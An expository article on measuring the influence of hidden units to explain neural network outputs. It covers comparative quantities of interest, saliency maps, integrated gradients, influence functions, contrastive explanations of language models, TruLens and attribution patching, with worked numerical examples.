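# Answering specific questions about a neural network with measures of internal influence

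## What a targeted explanation is and what it is built from

A targeted explanation of a neural network answers a specific question about the network's output by identifying the internal parts that drive that output. Researchers first developed the approach on image classifiers, which assign a label to a photograph. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) used the example of a photograph that the classifier VGG16 labels "sports car".

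The usual way to explain such a label is a heat map, which colours each pixel by its importance to the output. On this photograph, the heat map correctly marks the car, but this is not very informative because a convertible is also a car and has its own class in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train VGG16. Someone who asks "why a sports car rather than a convertible?" wants to know what separates the two labels, and a heat map for "sports car" mixes that with everything that makes the object a car. Leino and colleagues instead measured which units inside the network most raised the "sports car" output relative to the "convertible" output. In most of their pictures, the most influential unit picked out the top of the car.

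### Layers, units and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe the input, which for a colour photograph are the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Each unit in a later layer multiplies numbers from the layer before it by learned weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The final result is the unit's activation. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

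VGG16 is a convolutional network, so it runs the same small detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on combining explanation methods, pictures the activations of a convolutional layer as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the detector. A feature map is the slice of the cube that holds one detector's activations at all positions. For example, the feature map of a floppy-ear detector has high values wherever the image shows a floppy ear.

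Each activation in a feature map depends on only part of the photograph, called its receptive field, which gets larger in deeper layers. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the area that matters in practice, the effective receptive field, has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) profile and covers only a fraction of the theoretical field given by the network's wiring.

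The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Suppose a toy network has three classes, with logits of 4 for "sports car", 3 for "convertible" and 0 for "pickup". The probabilities are then about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If the "convertible" logit drops to 1, the probability of "sports car" rises to about 0.94, though its own logit is unchanged. A softmax probability always depends on the other classes' logits. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to generate images showing what a network had learned about a single class.

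The gradient of a score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each number the score depends on. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when that number rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the same procedure that supplies gradients during training, computes all of these derivatives in one backward pass from the output to the input. The same pass produces the derivative of the score with respect to every hidden unit, so computing derivatives for hidden units takes little more computation than computing them for the pixels alone.

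### Scoring the pixels of one input

Simonyan and colleagues introduced the plain gradient saliency map by way of a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written out as a list of numbers. Here the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

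$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

$M_{ij}$ is the saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and $k$ runs over its three colour channels. A high value means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the class score a lot.

A saliency map is reasonable evidence about *where* an object is. Simonyan and colleagues combined their maps with a colour segmentation step, drew boxes around the results and entered ImageNet's 2013 localisation contest. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learned only from image labels, whereas the winner had trained for localisation.

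A gradient is a local measurement, though, so it can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives $x$ no importance, although $x$ is the only input that could have produced the output.

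Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a neutral reference such as a black image. It collects the gradient at every point on the straight line between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Intuitively, the picture fades in from black, and each pixel gets credit for the change in output it causes along the way. In the one-input example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to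 300 calls to the network.

They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type to satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. That claim has not held up in its original form. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points to published counterexamples and proves uniqueness under four different sets of conditions. The method is still well motivated, but whether it is the right one depends on which conditions a person accepts.

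### Two lines of work that needed each other

Saliency maps and integrated gradients score input pixels, and each result ties one input to one prediction. A pixel that falls on the roof of a car in one photograph may fall on the sky or the road in the next, so a ranking of pixels doesn't carry over between images, and averaging the rankings of a hundred photographs mostly produces a blur. Leino and colleagues make this point by noting that the same learned concept can appear in the input in many different ways, and that the influence of any particular pixel varies a great deal from image to image.

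The other line of work looks for whatever excites a unit. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus introduced a technique that reveals the input patterns that excite individual feature maps at any layer. Researchers can also search a dataset for the images that activate a unit most, or build an image from scratch. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains how to build one. The method starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, nudges the pixels in that direction, and repeats. Without extra constraints to keep the image natural, this tends to produce high-frequency noise. The result describes the unit in general, not its response to one photograph. It doesn't always point to a single concept, since one unit in the article responds to cats and foxes, and also to car bodies.

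This second approach does not show whether the unit matters to the prediction. A wheel detector, for example, may be strongly active on every picture of a sports car. But if it raises the scores for "sports car" and "convertible" by the same amount, it does not affect the choice between them, and if later layers do not use it, it does not affect the output at all. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that feature visualisation helps to show what a network detects, but not how the network gets from those detections to a decision.

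That article and the paper by Leino and colleagues both appeared in 2018, and both close the gap by measuring the effect of hidden units on the output and then visualizing the units that matter. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* multiplies each activation by its gradient, which lets a viewer see how much the floppy-ear detector contributed to the label for one picture of a Labrador retriever. Its aim is an interactive display, and it groups units to keep that display readable, but the groups have to be recomputed for every image. Leino and colleagues want findings that hold across many images, so they make the set of images an explicit part of the explanation.

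### The four parts of a targeted explanation

The *quantity of interest* is the single number that the explanation is about, and it determines which question the explanation answers. For "why a sports car?" it can be the network's output for "sports car". For "why a sports car rather than a convertible?" it is the "sports car" output minus the "convertible" output, which Leino and colleagues call a comparative quantity. A unit that raises both outputs equally, such as the wheel detector, cancels out of the difference and so is not part of the answer.

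The *distribution of interest* is the set of inputs that the explanation covers, with a weight for each. Using one photograph explains one decision, using all the photographs labelled "sports car" explains how the network treats that class, and using the whole dataset identifies the units that matter in general. These explanations can differ a lot, since a unit may be decisive for one odd photograph and irrelevant to the rest.

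The *slice* splits the network into two parts. The lower part $h$ turns an input into hidden activations, and the upper part $g$ turns those activations into the quantity of interest, so the whole computation is $f = g \circ h$. The influence of a hidden unit is the derivative of $g$ with respect to that unit's activation, averaged over the distribution of interest. In the car example, the slice is a convolutional layer named conv4_1. The slice can also be the input itself. If the distribution is then a single photograph, the influence is the plain gradient that saliency maps use.

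The calculation produces a list of unit numbers and scores, but a label like "feature map 200" means nothing to a reader. The fourth part is therefore the *interpretation* of the units. It uses the tools of the second line of work to show the image regions that drive a unit, or other images that excite it. This part is less secure than the others. The chosen quantity, distribution and slice determine a unit's influence, but "it detects the roof" is a person's reading of some pictures, and it can be wrong even when the influence score is right.

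Influence here means sensitivity, the rate at which the quantity of interest changes when a unit's activation changes slightly. Attribution is the amount of the output, or of its change from a baseline, that is credited to a unit. The two can differ completely. At $x = 2$ in the one-input network above, the influence of $x$ is 0 and its attribution is 1.

### Influence functions and training data

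The word "influence" has another established use in machine learning. An influence function traces a prediction back to the training examples behind it. It is used to find which training photographs led the network to favour "sports car" over "convertible", whereas a measure of internal influence is used to find which hidden units favour it.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique from statistics to modern networks. They ask how the loss (the measure of error) on a test example would change if one training example were missing. Retraining the network once per example would be far too slow, so they estimate the effect of giving the training example $z$ slightly more weight:

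$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the network's trained weights, $L$ for the loss and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the training example's pull on the weights. $H^{-1}$ converts this pull into a change in the weights, accounting for how the rest of the training data resists it, and the first factor converts that change into a change in the test loss. This calculation varies the weights, whereas internal influence keeps them fixed and varies a hidden activation.

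The sign convention for influence scores differs between papers. In Koh and Liang's formula, a helpful training example has a negative value because giving it more weight lowers the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to text and flips the sign, so a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence.

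The estimate is good on a simple model. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits, then retrained it once without each of the 500 most influential training images. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones. But the theory assumes that the model has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of large networks.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how much this matters for language models. They trained pairs of small GPT-2-type models, one on a full body of text and one on the same text without any sentence that showed a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. Then they checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences as the source of what only the full model had learned. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern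 or fact. One of their rankings works like the sports car example. It takes a training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and subtracts its influence on the incorrect "The boy hurt herself", so that whatever the two sentences share should largely cancel.

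## Stating the question: the output, the inputs and the layer

The question "Why did the network label this photograph 'sports car'?" leaves open which number in the output to explain, whether the answer should hold for this photograph alone, and how deep in the network to look. The quantity of interest, the distribution of interest and the slice specify these choices, in that order. The table gives settings for eight questions, though several could reasonably be translated into other settings.

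| Question | Quantity of interest | Distribution of interest | Units to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why "sports car"? | "sports car" score | this photograph | a convolutional layer |
| Why "sports car" rather than "convertible"? | "sports car" score minus "convertible" score | this photograph, or all sports cars | a convolutional layer |
| What typifies the class "sports car"? | "sports car" score | all photographs labelled "sports car" | a late hidden layer |
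| Which units matter over the whole dataset? | score of whichever class the network predicts | all photographs | any hidden layer |
| What drives feature map 200? | total activation of that feature map | this photograph | the input pixels |
| What accounts for the change from a black image to this one? | "sports car" score | the line of images between the two | the input pixels |
| Why "is" and not "are"? | "is" score minus "are" score | one sentence, or many with singular subjects | the input words or a hidden layer |
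| Why this wrong word rather than the right one? | wrong word's score minus right word's score | one prompt and the text written so far | the input words or a hidden layer |

For the whole dataset, the quantity changes from photograph to photograph because the network predicts different classes. Using the "sports car" score throughout would instead show what changes that score across all kinds of photographs. For feature map 200, the quantity comes from a hidden layer instead of the output. Once researchers know that a unit matters, they use this setting to find out what it responds to.

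### Comparing two outputs

Take a small network with two hidden units, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and two class scores:

$$A = 3z_1 + z_2, \qquad B = 3z_1 - 2z_2$$

For "why A?", the influences are the derivatives of $A$, which are 3 for $z_1$ and 1 for $z_2$, so $z_1$ is the main reason by this measure. For "why A rather than B?", the quantity is $A - B = 3z_2$, and the influences are 0 for $z_1$ and 3 for $z_2$. $z_1$ has no influence on the comparison because it raises both scores at the same rate. $z_2$ has more influence here because it lowers $B$ as well as raising $A$. It would have an influence of 2 on the comparison even if it had no effect on $A$.

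Both answers are correct. Suppose there is a third class with a fixed score of 2, and both units have an activation of 1. Then $A$ scores 4 and wins, but without $z_1$ it would score 1 and lose. So $z_1$ explains why the network chose $A$ over the third class, but has nothing to do with why it chose $A$ over $B$.

For one photograph, Leino and colleagues also measured influence on the "sports car" output alone. The two most influential units then highlighted a wheel and the side of the car, instead of the roof highlighted in the comparison with "convertible". This is a single picture judged by eye, but we would expect this result from the arithmetic.

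### Logit or probability

The "score" in these quantities can be the logit or the softmax probability, and the choice affects the answer. Leino and colleagues defined their comparative quantity on softmax outputs. To see what this brings in, take the logarithm of the softmax formula and differentiate it with respect to a hidden activation $z$:

$$\log P_c = S_c - \log\sum_k e^{S_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z} - \sum_k P_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial z}$$

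The derivative of $P_c$ itself is $P_c$ times this. Since the probabilities sum to one, it can be rearranged as

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial z} = P_c\sum_{k\neq c} P_k\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z} - \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial z}\right)$$

Each term compares class $c$ with one competing class, weighted by that competitor's probability. The question "why A?" therefore becomes "why A rather than the others?", with the most likely competitors weighted most heavily. If A and B are the only classes in the small network above, $z_1$ has an influence of 3 on the logit of A but zero influence on the probability of A.

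The competitors' weights add up to $1 - P_c$, so the influence also shrinks as the network becomes confident. With both activations at 1, the probability of A is 0.953 and the influence of $z_2$ on it is about 0.136. If $z_2$ rises to 3, the probability is 0.9999 and the influence is about 0.0004, although the network's weights are the same. If these two inputs make up the distribution of interest, the first contributes over 99% of the average influence. An average over a whole class can therefore mainly reflect the photographs that the network classified with low confidence.

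Logits have a different weakness. Adding the same number to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so a unit that raises all the logits equally has no effect on the prediction. It still has a positive influence on the logit of A, so a researcher could mistake it for a reason for the prediction.

The difference between two logits avoids both problems. A common rise cancels, and the difference doesn't flatten out just because the softmax is near 1. It is also equal to the difference between the two log-probabilities, since the term $\log\sum_k e^{S_k}$ is the same in both. With a difference between plain probabilities, the cancellation is only approximate. If a wheel detector raises the logits of A and B at the same rate $a$ and leaves the other logits alone, its influence on $P_A - P_B$ is

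$$a\,(P_A - P_B)(1 - P_A - P_B)$$

Suppose a unit affects only the "pickup" logit, which rises at rate $a$ as the unit's activation increases. With logits of 4 for "sports car", 3 for "convertible" and 0 for "pickup", the probabilities are 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013. The unit's influence on the difference between the "sports car" and "convertible" probabilities then has a magnitude of about $0.006a$, which is small enough to ignore. If the "pickup" logit rises to 3, the magnitude is about $0.08a$, so part of the answer to "why a sports car rather than a convertible?" is now about pickups. The difference between the "sports car" and "convertible" logits doesn't depend on the "pickup" logit, so the logit difference is the better choice for a question about two named classes. Probability or log-probability suits a question about all the alternatives together.

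Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much the choice of output quantity matters in a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nguyen used integrated gradients to score the tokens of 120 question prompts by their importance to the next token's logit, then to its log-probability, and then to its probability. The three rankings agreed only moderately. Their Spearman correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were 0.57 for the logit and log-probability, 0.62 for the logit and probability, and 0.47 for the log-probability and probability.

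Integrated gradients can give different rankings for $P_c$ and $\log P_c$, as in that last figure, because it averages gradients over a line of points and $P_c$ changes along that line. At any one point, the two gradients differ only by the factor $P_c$ and so give the same ranking. Numerical error may add to the disagreement. In another test on this model, the scores missed the total they should add up to by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps along the line.

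### Choosing the inputs

The simplest distribution is a single input. Measuring influence at the pixels then gives the plain saliency map, and measuring it at a hidden layer shows which units that one decision was sensitive to.

Adding random noise to the input gives a slightly broader distribution of inputs. Averaging the pixel gradients over many noisy copies of a photograph reproduces SmoothGrad, which smooths out erratic changes in the gradient from one point to the next. Integrated gradients uses the gradient averaged over the line of images from a baseline to the input.

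Both distributions include images unlike anything in the training data, such as a car at 10% brightness. Leino and colleagues caution that a network's behaviour on such inputs is unpredictable, and one of the axioms behind their measure makes influence depend only on inputs in the chosen distribution. A person can still choose a line from a baseline, but their question then also covers the network's behaviour on the faded images.

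None of the earlier gradient methods that Leino and colleagues compared with their own averages over a class or a whole dataset. A class can be defined by the labels people gave or by the labels the network gave. The photographs that the network labelled "sports car" include some convertibles, and they are the natural set for explaining what the network treats as a sports car. The photographs that people labelled "sports car" include some that the network got wrong, so they are better for finding out why it misses some sports cars.

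### Choosing the layer

Leino and colleagues used the layer conv4_1 to picture what a unit responds to. Each unit in that layer depends on a limited region of the image, so the picture shows a distinct patch such as a wheel. They used the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units and comes after the convolutional layers, to find a small set of units that could recognise a whole class. Units there can combine evidence from the whole image, so a roof on the left and a roof on the right can both activate the same unit. These units are therefore better suited to findings about many photographs, but they are harder to picture.

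### Setting the question in TruLens

TruLens was a Python library for making these choices in code. Its maker, the company TruEra, credits a key set of its ideas to the paper by Leino and colleagues, some of whom created the library. Each choice of layer in TruLens is a "cut", which TruLens' *Attribution Parameterization* defines as a layer together with an anchor that selects the layer's input or its output. There are up to four cuts:

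- The attribution cut marks the units to score.
- The quantity cut marks the layer that supplies the quantity of interest.
- The distribution cut marks where to sample the inputs.
- The baseline cut marks where to define the baseline, if there is one.

Text can need all four, though photographs rarely do. There is no halfway point between the word "Hello" and a blank token, so a user can't draw a line between them. The user can instead draw the line between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. To score hidden units in a language model, a user therefore defines the baseline on the tokens, samples the line on the embeddings, scores a hidden layer and takes the quantity from the logits.

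TruLens' *Quantities of Interest* lists ready-made quantities for the predicted class, a chosen class, a comparison of two classes and the activation of an internal channel. Users can also write their own. The main tool, InternalInfluence, takes a model, the cuts, a quantity and a distribution. According to TruLens' *Attribution Methods*, giving it a pair of class numbers as the quantity compares the first class with the second.

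Two default settings can change the question without the user noticing. The library takes the quantity from the model's final output, so if the model ends in a softmax, the user has to move the quantity cut to get logits. The library also multiplies each gradient by the unit's activation, which gives an attribution instead of an influence. In the small network above, with activations of 1 for $z_1$ and 5 for $z_2$, the influences on $A$ are 3 and 1, but the default scores would be 3 and 5, which reverses the order.

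The documentation mistakenly gives Gaussian noise around an input as the distribution for Grad-CAM, a method that uses the influence of feature maps to locate an object. That description fits SmoothGrad instead.

The explanation library no longer appears to be under active development, and its name now refers to different software. The most recent release on record is version 0.13.4, dated 19 July 2023 (TruEra, *TruLens Explain*, 2023). The introduction to the old library, TruEra's *Welcome to TruLens!*, has instructions for installing a package called "trulens". On PyPI, the public index of Python packages, that name now leads to a library for tracking and evaluating applications that use large language models. That library took the name in version 1.0, when "trulens" replaced its separate evaluation package (TruLens, 2024). TruEra's 26 projects on PyPI do not include "trulens-explain".

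The evaluation library is active. TruLens' *Release Policies* describes a release about every week, and TruLens added tools for tracing coding agents in 2026. The old documentation is still a useful guide to posing a question precisely, but for new work, computing the gradients directly in a maintained framework such as PyTorch is safer.

### Contrastive explanations of language models

Comparative questions seem especially useful for language models, because choosing a single token involves many decisions at once. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary gradient method usually gives the most importance to the last word, "from". That word explains why the next one should end in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" also end that way. The word "dog"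 stood out when Yin and Neubig asked why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" stood out when the alternative was "walking".

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods. For a target token $y_t$ and an alternative $y_f$, which they call the foil, the basic ingredient is the gradient of the difference between the model's outputs $q$ for the two, taken with respect to the embedding $x_i$ of each input token:

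$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

Contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute values of this gradient's entries. Contrastive gradient × input takes the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding, so the score can be positive or negative. Contrastive erasure replaces the token's embedding with zeros and directly measures how far the gap between target and foil narrows, but it requires running the model again for each erased token.

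These scores were tested on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, where a rule identifies the word that determines which sentence is correct. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", that word is "sketch", which requires a singular verb. Across 12 types of sentence pair, contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary scores did, in both GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. Ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. In most cases, the advantage of contrastive scores was greater when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

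Ten graduate students in machine learning predicted which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. They gave 4,000 answers, on sentences chosen so that the model was right half the time.

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Correct when the model was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
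| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions did significantly better, but the gain in accuracy was only about 1.5 percentage points. When the model was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful, the students did little better than chance. The test also favoured contrastive explanations, because the students had to choose between the two words the explanation compared.

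In a later study, *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) found less difference between contrastive and ordinary explanations. They compared the two on four text-classification datasets, using three types of model in three sizes each. They also asked people to mark the words that justified a label, with and without a named alternative, in 100 short biographies. The two kinds of explanation agreed closely for both the models and the people.

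This result doesn't necessarily contradict Yin and Neubig. One of the datasets, SST2, has only the labels "positive" and "negative", so explaining one label comes close to comparing it with the other. A next-token prediction has tens of thousands of alternatives, so a comparison can remove much more. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a comparison always adds something.

More recent work has moved from grammar to realistic failures. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, asked why small Qwen3 models chose a wrong token over a correct one on four benchmarks. They explained the difference between the two tokens' logits with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the difference backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. In one case, a prompt forbade commas but the model wrote one. The word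 "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma. It clearly did in a larger model, but not in the smallest one.

Tan and colleagues could not ask such a question about most of the failures. They looked for the earliest token at which the answer went wrong and a replacement that would correct it. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the right one's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. The share of failures that met these conditions was 17.0% on agent tasks, 19.6% on coding, 20.8% on following instructions and 40.7% on mathematics.

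In coding, agent tasks and instructions, a map over the input tokens was enough to show what had gone wrong in most of the usable failures. In mathematics, many failures remained unexplained even after an analysis of the intermediate layers. For example, one model wrote that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4 and then chose "0" as the next digit instead of "1". A map over the input tokens is unlikely to show why if the fault lies in how the model calculated the power. Tan and colleagues already knew the right answer when they judged by hand whether each map explained a failure, so these results are better evidence that the method can suggest causes than that it finds them reliably.

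For generated text, one must also decide which tokens can receive credit. If a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", its own words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but the meaning comes from "black". In Nguyen's test on question prompts, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the user's question 25%. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. Someone who wants to know what in the prompt led to an answer should therefore specify that only prompt tokens can receive credit.

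### Badly posed questions

The calculation returns a score for any pair of classes, any set of inputs and any layer, whether or not the question makes sense. Choosing a poor alternative class is probably the easiest mistake to make. If we ask why the network chose "sports car" rather than "teapot", the answer will mostly describe cars in general, because the two classes share so little that the comparison removes almost nothing. The alternative should be a class that the network might plausibly have chosen.

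Comparing the output with one alternative, even a plausible one, answers only one question. Yin and Neubig grouped alternative words by the input words that GPT-2 used to rule them out. For the target "black", one group consisted mostly of other colours and another mostly of nationalities and places. The answers to "why black rather than white?" and "why black rather than Asian?" therefore depend on different input words, though both explain the same output.

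The reader may also have a different alternative in mind. In an example from *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), the reasons for hiring a person rather than not hiring them can differ from the reasons for hiring that person rather than another candidate. Naming the alternative keeps the reader from mistaking an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

Averaging over a class can also hide differences between its subgroups. Suppose a unit has an influence of +2 on half of the photographs in a class and −2 on the other half. Its average influence is 0, the same as that of a unit the network never uses. If one subgroup makes up 90% of the class, the average mostly describes that subgroup. The influence over a class is the weighted average of the influences over its subgroups, so a researcher can compute each one separately and still recover the overall figure.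 When the subgroups are unknown, wide variation in a unit's influence across photographs suggests that they may exist.

The choice of layer can also make an answer useless. At the last layer, the units are the logits, so the influences on $A - B$ are 1 for the logit of A, −1 for the logit of B and 0 for all the others, which only restates the question. At the pixels, the scores for one photograph rarely apply to another.

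Between these extremes, the answer can change with depth. In one failure that Tan and colleagues traced, the model should have started its answer with an angle bracket but wrote "First". At layer 16, the evidence favored the bracket. Layers 18, 20 and 23 added support for "First", which won by a wide margin. Someone who examined only layer 16 would have expected the right answer, so the calculation is worth repeating at several layers.

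## Computing the influence of hidden units

After a researcher has chosen the quantity, the distribution and the slice, one formula gives the influence of every hidden unit. With $h$ as the lower part of the network, $g$ as the upper part and $z = h(x)$ as the hidden activations, Leino and colleagues define the influence of unit $j$ over the distribution $P$ as

$$\chi_j^s(f,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x)\big)\right]$$

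where $s$ is the slice and $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}$ is the average over the inputs, each weighted by its probability. The derivative holds every other unit at the slice fixed and applies at $h(x)$, the activations that $x$ really produces. For $N$ photographs that all count equally, the formula becomes an ordinary average:

$$\hat\chi_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x_n)\big)$$

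### From photographs to a ranking

In practice, the calculation has five steps:

1. Run a photograph forward through the network, and store the activations at the slice.
2. Continue to the output and compute the quantity of interest.
3. Backpropagate from that quantity and stop at the slice. This gives the derivative for every unit there.
4. Repeat for the other photographs and average each unit's derivatives.
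5. Rank the units. A positive average means that raising the activation tends to raise the quantity, a negative one means that it tends to lower it, and the size shows how strongly.

In a convolutional layer, these steps give a separate score for every position in a feature map. One way to score the map as a whole is to add up these scores, which gives the effect of raising every position by the same small amount.

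Computing the influences takes one forward pass and one partial backward pass per photograph, however many units the slice contains. At conv4_1, VGG16 produces 512 feature maps with 28 × 28 activations each, so a single backward pass gives about 400,000 derivatives. Switching off the same activations one at a time would take about 400,000 forward passes per photograph.

The difference is larger for language models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Activation patching, the usual way to measure the effect of one activation, replaces it with its value on a second prompt and runs the model again. Attribution patching estimates the same effect by multiplying the derivative by the difference between the two activations. It covers every component with only two forward passes and one backward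 pass for each pair of prompts.

An average over a sample of photographs also has a sampling error. If a unit's derivative has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across the distribution, the average over $N$ random photographs is typically off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100 photographs, this is 0.05, so a difference of 0.01 between two units may be due to sampling error.

### A worked example

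Suppose a slice has two units and the quantity is $g = \max(z_1 + z_2 - 1,\ 0)$, which is zero unless the two activations add up to more than 1. The distribution gives equal weight to four inputs.

| Input | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_1+z_2-1$ | $g$ | Derivative for $z_1$ | Derivative for $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
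| D | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit has an influence of (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Raising $z_1$ by 0.01 on all four inputs would therefore raise the average of $g$ by 0.005. Each unit's influence would be 1 over A and C alone and 0 over B and D alone.

These figures hold only for small changes. On input C, where the derivative is 1, lowering $z_1$ from 1 to 0 would lower $g$ by only 0.5, not 1, because $g$ reaches zero. On input B, where the derivative is 0, raising $z_1$ from 0.2 to 1 would still raise $g$ to 0.3.

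Kramár and colleagues found errors like the one on input B in attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token draws on other tokens. Attention computes these weights with a softmax, which is almost flat when one token has nearly all the weight, so its derivative can be close to zero even when the second prompt would shift the weight to a different token. To fix this, they recompute the softmax exactly and use derivatives only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

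Averaging over more inputs doesn't necessarily remove these errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in GPT-2. Four components accounted for 80% of the error, and a component's error on one set of prompts was a good predictor of its error on another. In two larger models, they measured exact effects on some prompts, calculated each component's average error and used it to correct the estimates for new prompts. On a task where the model completes factual statements, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%, so most of that error was systematic and would have remained with a larger sample.

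### When positive and negative influences cancel

Even exact derivatives can have a misleading average. Suppose $g = z_1(2z_2 - 1)$, where $z_1$ is always 1 and $z_2$ is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half. The derivative with respect to $z_1$ is $2z_2 - 1$, which is +1 on the first half and −1 on the second. Its average is 0, but setting $z_1$ to 0 would change the output on every input, from 1 or −1 to 0.

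Splitting the inputs into subgroups helps only if the researcher knows how to divide them. A more general remedy comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a simulation's inputs affect its result. In 1991, Morris proposed changing one input at a time by a fixed step, from many starting points, and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the effects. Because positive and negative effects can cancel in the mean, Campolongo and colleagues averaged the absolute values instead, as *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) explains. Researchers commonly plot this average against the standard deviation, according to *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025).

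Another remedy is to average the squared derivative, a measure that *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) credits to Sobol' and Kucherenko. Squaring gives rare, large derivatives much more weight. In the example above, the mean absolute derivative and the mean squared derivative of $z_1$ are both 1. A unit with a derivative of 10 on one photograph in a hundred, and 0 on the rest, has the same mean squared derivative but a mean absolute derivative of only 0.1.

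Kramár and colleagues also take absolute values before averaging over prompts. This removes the score's sign, so a unit that pushes the network towards "sports car" can rank beside one that pushes it away. The ordinary average is therefore worth reporting too. If the two averages have the same size, the derivative never changes sign across the inputs. If the ordinary average is much smaller, positive and negative values have cancelled.

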